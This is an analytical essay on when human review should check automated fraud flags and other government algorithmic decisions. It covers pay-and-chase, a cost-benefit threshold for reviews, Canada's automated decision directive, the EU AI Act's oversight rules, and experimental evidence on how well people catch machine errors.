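Coglianese thinks American law can already accommodate automated decisions. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. In the same way, an agency could describe an algorithm's goal and the data it uses, and show that it performs at least as well as the current process. He expects good software to do well under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, because it should make fewer errors at a lower cost.

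The comparison with a thermometer has limits, because a thermometer measures the temperature on which the fine depends, while a fraud score measures how closely a claim resembles past cases. The company can also check its reading with a second thermometer, but a claimant has no similar way to check a score, especially if the method is secret. In 2011 Houston's school district declined to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of low scores from a formula that it did not disclose to them. In 2017 a federal court ruled in favour of the teachers who challenged the practice.

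Coglianese worries that the automated state lacks feeling, and he proposes a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. Software would take over the paperwork, and officials would have time to listen to people and help them. According to one study, US federal employees now spend about 2 percent of their working time communicating with anyone outside their agency. But a sympathetic official who cannot restart a payment is little use to a family that cannot pay the rent. If the official can restart it, the claimant still gets a human decision, which the right to empathy was meant to replace.

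### Paying first and chasing later

Officials who fight fraud care more about when the state acts than about who decides. Bagdoyan's *Combating Fraud* (2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, estimates that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. During the pandemic, fraudsters probably took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of everything paid. Many programmes had let applicants vouch for their own eligibility so that money would go out quickly. Investigators call paying first and trying to recover the money later "pay-and-chase", and Bagdoyan testified that investigation and prosecution recover "pennies on the dollar".

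Simple data matching can stop some improper payments before they are made. In *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026), Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, describes Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks payments against lists of ineligible people, including the dead. Its first year of access to the full federal death records brought net benefits of $109 million. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (2026), Weidinger wants Congress to extend data sharing to permanent and emergency benefits, citing an improper payment rate of 36 percent in one pandemic unemployment programme. Federal News Network's *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (2026) reports that the Education Department and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance, are also promoting preventing improper payments over trying to recover them afterwards.

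Improper payments include honest mistakes and payments that an agency lacks the paperwork to verify, as well as fraud. GAO puts the latest annual total at $186 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, has reported an error rate of at least 23 percent for 21 years running. This is a lasting problem, but it does not mean that nearly a quarter of the money is lost to fraud.

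Volume is the strongest practical objection to a human check before every hold. FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* reports that the CMS anti-fraud centre handles 4 to 5 million claims a day with about 500 staff. If all of them only reviewed flags, at half an hour per flag, they could get through 8,000 a day, or at most one claim in 500. Software therefore selects the claims for a second look.

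Yet in 2025 CMS lawyers, investigators and other staff began meeting twice a week to decide which of the riskiest payments to stop, and the centre's acting director says they saved almost $2 billion in less than a year. Thomas calls a "human in the loop" vital. MeriTalk reports that Ken Dieffenbach, who leads the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, wants the government to pause suspect claims and review them more closely before paying. These officials support a quick hold followed by a review, which conflicts with the strict position only because the hold is itself an adverse action.

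Whether an automatic hold is worth it depends on how much the delay harms innocent claimants. Suppose each payment in the invented example is $1,000 and the agency would recover only 5 percent of any wrong payment. Holding all 47,400 flagged payments until someone has checked them would save $17.1 million on the 18,000 wrong claims. That is about $580 for each of the 29,400 correct claims, so the holds do more good than harm if the delay does less than $580 worth of harm to an innocent claimant on average.

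But pay-and-chase works badly mainly against people who disappear with the money. If three-quarters of the wrong claims are honest mistakes by people the agency still pays, it might recover 80 percent of those sums from later payments. The saving then falls to about $7 million and the break-even cost of delay to about $240. A large hospital can probably absorb a short delay on a $1,000 bill, but a claimant who misses the rent may lose far more than $240. The CMS official says the centre's work returns about $14 for every dollar spent, but that ratio leaves out the losses that delays cause honest doctors and patients.

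### Errors that nobody reports

Those who favour automation rely on measurement and quick appeals to deal with the mistakes that remain. Both can fail together if an agency learns of false flags only from successful appeals, because it will count everyone who doesn't appeal as correctly flagged. If only one in ten wrongly flagged people appeals, and all who appeal win, the invented agency knows of 2,940 errors and may report an error rate of 6 percent when the true rate is 62 percent.

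Random audits can measure the error rate without a check of every flag. Carefully investigating 1,000 flags chosen at random would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points and take roughly 500 hours, compared with 23,700 hours to check them all. This is a good argument for Huq's preference for audits, but an audit still needs people who can establish the facts, and it directly helps only the people whose cases it covers.

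Appeals come after the harm, as British families found in 2025 when the tax authority stopped their Child Benefit because of incomplete travel records. Green adds that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review, and that those who do may wait a long time for a remedy. Neither he nor Huq estimates how many people appeal.

Optional safeguards can have very low take-up. Bagdoyan describes tools that protect food-stamp cards against theft, which recipients had to switch on themselves. Card processors reported that only 5 to 10 percent of recipients used the apps that offered these tools. Officials and other groups said this was because the tools were optional, seemed hard to enrol in or were inaccessible. People whose benefit has already stopped have a stronger reason to act, so a larger share of them may well appeal against false flags.

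Even a much higher appeal rate would leave many people wrongly flagged. If half of the 29,400 people with false flags appealed, and careful reviewers cleared 80 percent of those who appealed, 17,640 people would still be wrongly flagged. If the same reviewers checked every flag before the agency acted, 5,880 would be.

A flagged person's failure to respond is also hard to interpret. By late December 2024, the IRS had neither cleared nor confirmed roughly 1.8 million flagged tax returns. Some probably came from thieves who gave up, but others may have come from taxpayers who never saw the IRS's letter or could not prove their identity.

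Faster appeals shorten the harm only for people who appeal. An agency could protect the others by continuing to pay until it has heard from the claimant or checked the case itself, much as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required in welfare cases. But it could then no longer stop payments as early as fraud investigators want, and some of the money would go to people it never finds again.

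## The case for matching the check to the harm

Many regulators take a position between requiring a check on every flag and not relying on checks. They hold that the check should be stronger when the action against the person is more harmful and harder to undo. On this view, an arrest needs much more review than a letter asking for a payslip. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises them to use "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts that lower risks may justify lighter oversight.

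### A rule for when to check

An agency can turn this view into a rule. It should check a flag before acting on it when

*q* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *m* × *L*.

The left side is the harm that a check prevents. A flag is false with probability *q*, reviewers clear a share *d* of the false flags, and each one cleared spares an innocent person harm worth *H*. The right side is what the check costs. Every review takes staff time worth *c*. Reviewers also wrongly clear a share *m* of the true flags, and the public loses *L* each time.

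At the invented benefits agency, about 62 percent of flags are false, and careful reviewers clear 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the true ones. Suppose half an hour of a reviewer's time costs £20 and the agency loses £1,500 on each wrong claim that a reviewer lets through. This loss averages 0.38 × 0.1 × £1,500, or £57, per flag, so each check costs £77 in all. If acting on a false flag does harm worth *H*, a check prevents an average of 0.62 × 0.8 × *H*, or 0.496 × *H*. The check is therefore worth making once *H* exceeds about £155.

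Only £20 of the £77 is staff time, so agencies save little by rushing reviews. Doubling the review time would raise the threshold only to £196, even if the extra time improved nothing. A hurried review that clears just 20 percent of false flags would be worthwhile only where *H* exceeded £460, even if the reviewer's time were free.

The threshold also falls as the software makes more errors. Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, puts the error rate of Michigan's unemployment system at 93 percent. With *q* at 0.93 and the other numbers unchanged, a check is worth its cost once *H* exceeds £41.

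*H* is an average, so a few ruinous cases can account for most of it. If nine in ten innocent people lose £50 when a payment stops, and the tenth loses a home at a cost of £5,000, the average is £545. An agency that considered only the typical £50 loss would skip the check, although the average harm is more than three times the threshold. Ng reports that 1,100 of the more than 40,000 people wrongly accused in Michigan filed for bankruptcy. If each bankruptcy cost $10,000, the bankruptcies alone would add about $275 to the average harm.

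Reversible harm counts for less only if the agency actually reverses it. Suppose an agency wrongly imposes a £300 penalty and refunds it in full to anyone who appeals. If one in ten people appeal, the average loss is still £270 and the check is worth its cost. If half appeal, the average loss is £150, just below the threshold. An appeal cannot undo a night in a cell, so *H* stays close to its full value for an arrest.

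The same method can be used to work out when one check is not enough. Suppose a second careful reviewer examines every flag that a colleague has upheld, and the agency acts only if both agree. The share of false flags that survive falls from 20 to 4 percent, while the share of true flags wrongly cleared rises from 10 to 19 percent. The extra review is worthwhile once *H* exceeds about £611. At a high enough *H*, acting even on flags that two people have upheld does more harm than good, and the agency should find better evidence or drop the action.

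| Harm to each innocent person | Best course in the example |
|---|---|
| Under £155 | Act on the flag |
| £155 to £611 | One careful review before acting |
| £611 to £17,400 | Two independent reviews before acting |
| Over £17,400 | Do not act on this evidence |

These figures hold only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same blurred photograph or the same wrong earnings record, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second review costs money while protecting hardly anyone.

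### Payments during the check

The rule treats the check as instant. If the agency stops payments while it waits for a reviewer, innocent claimants suffer some of the harm anyway. When the wait costs each of them £100, the check prevents only *H* − £100 of harm, and the threshold rises from £155 to £255.

If payments continue, innocent claimants lose nothing during the check, but the agency keeps paying the wrong claims. Suppose the check takes four weeks, a wrong claim costs £100 a week, and the agency later recovers half of the money. It then loses £200 on each wrong claim that the reviewer correctly stops, or about £68 averaged over all flags, and the threshold rises to about £293. If the agency could recover everything from later payments, the threshold would stay at £155.

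Continuing to pay is the better choice in this example if four weeks without the money would cause an innocent claimant more than about £138 of harm. It probably would for a household living on the benefit, but it might not for a company waiting for a refund. The break-even figure doubles to £276 if fraudsters disappear with all the money. Faster reviews are worth paying for in either case. Cutting the wait from four weeks to one would reduce the £68 to £17, so the agency could spend up to £51 more on each review.

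### Putting a price on a right

Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think an agency should not weigh a person's right to fair treatment against its budget. Frank Pasquale, who argues that nobody should tempt people into trading away a human decision, would probably be one of them. The rule also adds together losses that fall on different people, since the innocent claimant bears *H* while everyone else gets the savings. A calculation in pounds can also understate harm to the poor, whose losses look small beside those of a business even when they mean a week without food.

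Defenders can reply that the law already adjusts procedure to the stakes, as American courts do under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines procedural fairness as a principle whose requirements increase or decrease with the significance of a decision and its effect on a person's rights. An agency with a fixed number of reviewers also has to ration their time. If it gives every flag the same half hour, the people facing the worst consequences get less review than they would if time were allotted by harm.

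The rule can also give more weight to harm to innocent people. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the agency counts each pound of harm to an innocent person as ten pounds of its own money, the threshold in the example drops from £155 to about £16. To protect the poor, the agency could measure harm in weeks of a household's income.

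The reply is weaker on the right itself. Suppose *H* is £150 and the agency follows the unweighted rule. It then knowingly takes £150 from each of 29,400 innocent people, about £4.4 million in total, because checking would cost slightly more than it saved. Someone who believes the state owes each of those people a hearing will not accept the cost as a reason to deny it. The state could compensate them afterwards, but it would first have to identify them, which would require the checks it had decided not to make.

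Lawmakers can sort decisions into classes and require a person's involvement in the more serious ones, which avoids having to estimate the harm in each case. Canada and the EU have both done this.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, and federal departments have had to comply since April 2020. Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and publish the result. The table lists the levels. Its score ranges come from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and its rules on decisions come from the April 2023 text of the directive.

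| Level | Usual effects | Score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software may make it |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software may make it |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person must make it |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person must make it |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also build in specific points where a person intervenes before the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration.

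The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior staff, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III. The draft proposed that reviewers at the upper levels check the software's results for accuracy and appropriateness, and that departments record each time a person overrides the software. The scoring tool's May 2026 instructions still link the extent of human involvement to the level.

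The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists software the directive covers, including systems that estimate the probability of fraud, match data from several sources or use facial recognition to pick people out for extra scrutiny. These systems count even if an officer makes the final decision, and opening an investigation into someone's conduct is itself a decision under the directive. But the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that set the agency up. It also leaves out software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Michigan's averaging rule would be hard to classify because it was simple arithmetic, but the state used it to infer that people had lied.

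The questionnaire matches checks to harm only loosely. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the effects on people, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them, account for 52 of those points, the type of decision for 8, and questions about the data for 55. A system with the maximum for effects and decision type, and nothing elsewhere, would score 36 percent and land at Level II, where software may decide alone. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but even the most harmful one needs about 26 of them before a person must make the decision.

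A department can lower a system's score by 15 percent if it earns at least 80 percent of the points available for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures. A system with 98 points, or 58 percent, would drop to 49 percent, which moves it from Level III to Level II and removes the mandatory human decision. Under the rule above, better data justifies a lighter check because it makes flags less likely to be false, but consulting interest groups has no such direct effect. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one, so a department that knows little about its own system can get a lower score.

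### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as Statewatch's *Annex I* sets out. The entry on private credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits has no such exemption.

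The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples for people who apply the Act, classes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler then assesses the claim. The Commission's reason is that a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. This classification covers flags that Article 22 of the GDPR probably misses. Tools that only translate an application or summarise a medical report for a case handler can escape the high-risk rules. The Commission's examples for police work treat software that predicts whether a specific person will commit a crime as a listed use, but not software that scans a crime scene for weapons or other hazards.

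The Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover a simple comparison of a bank balance with a savings limit, but Canada's directive can cover rule-based systems that replace or assist judgment.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the context and how independently the system operates. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to review each flag before an agency acts on it. A welfare agency could comply with staff who can override the software but seldom look at individual cases, although Article 22 might still require more.

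Biometric identification, such as matching a face against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two checkers, and the two checkers may work for different organisations. If the operator's colleague only glances at the same two photographs, the second check may add little.

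EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Urgency can sometimes justify this, because a police officer who waits for a second opinion may lose a dangerous suspect, which makes *L* very large. But the exception applies whether or not a case is urgent, and it covers the fields in which a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty or their right to stay in a country. Using it broadly would weaken the check where the harm is greatest.

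Neither Canada nor the EU uses the share of false flags to decide when a human check is required. The EU treats two systems with the same purpose the same way even if 10 percent of one system's flags are wrong and 90 percent of the other's are, although a check on the less accurate one would protect far more people.

### Dates for the EU rules

The high-risk rules for the uses on the Act's list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which grew out of the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national bodies that are to assess compliance were not in place on time.

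The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, policing and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare agency that starts using a fraud-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has until August 2030 to provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. Until then, a claimant whom the software wrongly flags must rely on data protection law and national rules.

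## Studies of whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The rule for deciding when to check a flag depends on the share of false flags that reviewers clear and the share of true flags they clear by mistake. The careful reviewers at the invented benefits agency cleared 80 percent of false flags and 10 percent of true ones. Researchers have tried to measure how well real people catch a machine's mistakes, often by showing them machine answers that the researchers know are wrong.

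A good tool often improves people's decisions on average, but it can also make them less likely to notice when it is wrong. The better average may not help someone wrongly flagged, who needs the reviewer to notice the mistake.

### Benefits staff with AI advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one experiment. In mid-2025 they gave 125 caseworkers a 45-question multiple-choice test on California's food stamp rules. The caseworkers helped people apply for benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and had four years' experience on average. Thirty-one answered alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 53 to 100 percent of the time.

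Caseworkers who answered alone got 49 percent right, and those with suggestions got 70 percent. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those with no suggestion got 38 percent right, those with a correct one got 73 percent, and those with a wrong one got 18.5 percent. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy from 75 to about 30 percent. Many caseworkers must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

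On these questions, a correct suggestion added about 35 points and a wrong one took away about 20, so a chatbot that was right only 36 percent of the time would break even. An agency that looked only at average accuracy could approve a tool that was wrong more often than right, even though its wrong suggestions led staff to make more mistakes.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Someone who accepts right and wrong results equally often is no better than the coin-tosser in the earlier example. The caseworkers also ignored good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

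The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could judge the suggestion only by what they already knew. In a fraud check, a reviewer who can ask an employer for payroll records has much more evidence. The caseworkers also worked under unusually good conditions, with no clients waiting, yet 37 percent of them failed a check on whether they were reading carefully.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*) tested a tool that helps staff collect evidence. They worked with Colorado's labor department to train language models to suggest topics and draft questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers, whose accounts of why a job ended often differ. In a randomised trial on past claims, some adjudicators prepared questions with the tool and others without it. The department's quality reviewers then assessed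 the results.

Adjudicators who worked without the tool during the trial did equally good work in about the same time as those who used it, although adjudicators rated the tool highly and its questions were much better than those in the old case files. The tool's only possible benefit was to reduce the differences between adjudicators. Taking part in the trial may have improved their work, perhaps because they knew somebody would grade it. If Colorado had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have credited the tool with the whole improvement.

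Staff may also stop using a tool after the first weeks. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles.

### Checking a face match

A person who checks a face match usually sees only the two photographs that the software compared. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed such pairs to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs, nine of different people whom a commercial face recognition system would have matched and three of the same person. The volunteers did not see the software's result.

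The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest software setting they would pass. At the loosest settings, the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches from the loosest band and 21 percent of those from the strictest. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection.

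A strict setting therefore leaves fewer false matches, but reviewers are more than twice as likely to miss each one as they are under a loose setting. For every million comparisons of different people, about 900 false matches fall in the loosest band and nine in the strictest. At the volunteers' rates, reviewers would miss about 77 of the 900 and about two of the nine, so the strict setting still protects far more people.

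Error rates in real reviews could be higher or lower than these. The researchers chose the most similar false matches in each band and the least similar genuine ones, so typical pairs should be easier. But their photographs were all sharp and well lit, unlike most stills from a security camera. Reviewers also did nearly twice as badly with some companies' software as with others', although the four systems were about equally accurate. An agency that compares only the software's own error rates would miss this difference.

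The volunteers also rejected many genuine matches, which makes a check harder to justify. If a reviewer at the invented benefits agency matched their record in the strictest band, clearing 79 percent of false flags but also 33 percent of true ones, the harm at which a check becomes worthwhile would rise from £155 to about £425.

Reviewers usually know that the software has declared a match. In an experiment that Howard and two colleagues published in 2020, several hundred volunteers rated the similarity of face pairs, some labeled to show that a computer or another person had already judged them the same or different. The labels shifted the ratings by about one full step on the scale, whether the judgment supposedly came from a computer or a person. Volunteers could still tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones just as well, but they needed less evidence to agree with a "match" label. The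 later rate of 21 percent, from volunteers who saw no label, is therefore probably lower than it would be for reviewers who know the software's verdict.

Police sometimes ask a witness to confirm a match by picking the suspect from a set of photographs. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested this with 104 students. The students learned a stranger's face by separating photographs of him from photographs of other men, took a short break and then looked at six faces one at a time. Some lineups included the man they had studied. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar face software found in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs.

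Students picked the real man 55 percent of the time when he was in the lineup. They picked the innocent lookalike in 8 percent of lineups after the software searched 500 photographs, 9 percent after it searched 5,000 and 20 percent after the largest search. In the lineups from the largest search, they picked each of the other five innocent faces about 8 percent of the time on average, less than half as often as the lookalike.

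The witness's choice does not independently confirm the software's match here, because both the search and the witness select whoever looks most like the culprit. A larger database makes a close lookalike easier to find, and police databases can be thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment, so the problem may be worse in practice. The experiment was small, though. Its figure of 20 percent rests on 21 choices, and all the men in the photographs were Black, because the researchers had the most images of that group.

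Earlier studies, which Argueta and colleagues summarise, found similar difficulties among professionals. Facial examiners who compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport pictures found the right one about 70 percent of the time. Later research found that more accurate software made the examiners' task harder, because its lists contained more convincing lookalikes. Longer lists also led examiners to make more false identifications and miss more correct matches.

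### Advice that fits what people already believe

A reviewer can also accept the machine's advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers from a prediction of poor performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

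In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a preference for the algorithm's advice nor this bias against minority teachers. The third experiment took place soon after the scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

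These experiments compare trust in a machine with trust in a person. Participants who trusted both equally would show no automation bias by this measure, even if they trusted both too much. The result for civil servants is encouraging, but it may depend on how recent the scandal was.

ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023) summarises an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which Dutch police officers trusted a predictive system only when it confirmed what they already thought. An officer like this will catch a false flag on someone who seems harmless, but will see a false flag on someone they already suspect as confirmation. The check therefore gives least protection to the people whom police are most inclined to suspect.

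In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

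What people say about software is a poor guide to how they will use it. In late 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025). They asked respondents to imagine being a judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant when an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program was "75% (probable) sure" of having recognised the suspect.

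Support for the warrant was almost the same with the eyewitness as with the software, and about five points higher with either than with the informant. One respondent wrote that "facial recognition don't lie". Some respondents who said they did not trust the software, or thought it could be racially biased, still said they would probably issue the warrant.

The scenario had no correct answer, so it shows how much weight people give to a match, not whether they can spot a false one. It also left out how many faces the program had searched. Argueta and colleagues found that this number can affect how easily a witness mistakes the program's candidate for the culprit.

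### Why the results disagree

One way to compare the studies is to divide how often people accept right results by how often they accept wrong ones. This ratio distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who decides at random.

Doctors in one experiment accepted more of a language model's advice, both right and wrong, when it came with a citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without advice from the model, and that their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent with it. When the advice had no supporting citation, they adopted 34 percent of the right advice on questions they had answered incorrectly on their own, and gave way to wrong advice on 8 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. With a citation, those figures rose to 77 and 65 percent.

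| Task | Accept a right result | Accept a wrong result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face pairs, loosest band | 67% | 8.5% | 7.9 |
| Face pairs, strictest band | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Lineup after a search of 500 photos | 55% | 8% | 6.7 |
| Lineup after a search of 24,000 photos | 55% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Medical advice without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 4.3 |
| Medical advice with a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 1.2 |
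| Careful reviewer in the invented agency | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |

The tasks are too different for an exact ranking, but the differences within each task are large. The same kind of people were much worse at catching more convincing mistakes.

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have evidence besides the machine's output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the allegation as well as seen the score. This is some of the best evidence for human checks because it comes from trained staff making real decisions, but the result depends on the staff having that other information.

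It also matters whether the person or the machine is better at the task. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports an exception, a study of one judge whose decisions did not become more accurate with an algorithm's help, even though the judge did better than the algorithm alone.

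Reviewers seem to have more to offer a crude fraud filter than a modern face recognition system. A reviewer with payslips will often have information that the filter lacks, but software is usually better than people at matching faces. A person can still help by noticing a scar or a tattoo that the software did not use, but cannot be expected to catch most mistakes just by looking harder.

How often a machine makes mistakes may affect how alert people are to them. Three-quarters of the face pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' study were false matches, which they warn may have made volunteers readier to answer "different". A guard at a building entrance might not see a false match for months. Fraud reviewers, by contrast, can see more false flags than true ones. That should make them sceptical, but only if they find out which flags were false. The caseworkers in Los Angeles got no such feedback,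 and their agreement with the chatbot did not fall even when it was often wrong.

Workload and pressure to agree are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on software, and that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for a decision. The face-matching volunteers judged only twelve pairs, with no time limit, so an official with a queue of several thousand flags may do worse.

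Blame can push a reviewer towards upholding a flag or clearing it. A reviewer who clears a fraudster may have to explain the loss, but one who upholds a false flag may hear no more about it if the person never appeals. Holding reviewers accountable therefore helps innocent people only if managers also look for false flags that reviewers upheld. Volunteers in laboratory studies don't face these consequences. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* describes a study that may add evidence on decisions in criminal investigations. In July 2026 the researchers were still seeking at least 120 responses.

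### Tests of ways to improve review

An agency could ask reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the software's. In another of their experiments, Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, then showed them advice and let them revise the prediction. In 79 percent of cases, respondents gave the advice less than half the weight in their final answer. Asking for a judgment first would therefore limit the damage from bad advice, but it would also reduce the benefit of good advice. It may also not be enough on its own, since the physicians had answered the same questions without help, yet wrong advice with a citation still led them to abandon 65 percent of their right answers.

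A stricter version never shows the reviewer the software's verdict, and the agency acts only if the reviewer and the software agree. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and face recognition software judged pairs of faces independently, and combining their results improved accuracy. But reviewers who receive only flagged cases know the verdict anyway, so the agency would have to mix in unflagged cases, which adds to the workload.

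Explanations often fail to help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether a model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but explanations that contradicted themselves made people rely less on wrong ones. The Dutch police officers kept to their own judgment even when the system explained its advice.

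*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is an experiment on parole decisions, and its title refers to its more favourable result. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. But agreement also rises when people accept more correct advice, so this measure alone cannot show whether they catch more mistakes.

In the 2025 experiment, clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers, whereas citations made the physicians easier to mislead. The difference may depend on whether people used the source to check the answer or took its presence as a sign that the answer was right. The physicians' result is also weaker evidence about citations themselves, because the advice with support may have differed in other ways from the advice without it. For a fraud flag, the safest equivalent of a source is to show the reviewer the underlying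 record, such as the payslip, and require them to state what it shows.

Software can also show how uncertain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which this helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. But Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which confidence scores did not improve accuracy because people and models made similar mistakes, and they caution that general warnings can make people distrust good advice. A fraud system could instead tell reviewers how many flags of the same type had proved false. That would help them decide how much to investigate, but it would not show them which flags are false.

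Training may help people catch a machine's mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the difference between the groups, but they did not test this, and cadets also differ from the public in age and education.

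In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) conclude that existing research does not settle which kinds of oversight work in benefits agencies or what training reviewers need. They advise agencies to monitor their own reviewers. One way is to plant cases with known answers in the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If a team clears 80 of 100 planted false flags, its true rate of catching false flags is probably between about 72 and 88 percent. The agency would also have to plant correct flags, because otherwise a team that rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

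Planted errors measure how well people review, but may not help them review better. The chatbot experiment in Los Angeles in effect planted up to 21 errors in 45 questions, and the caseworkers grew no more sceptical as they went on. To improve, reviewers would probably need to learn afterwards which errors they had missed. For the measurement to be accurate, the planted cases would also have to be as convincing as real ones. In the face-matching results, the same volunteers would look more than twice as reliable if tested only on false matches from the loosest band.

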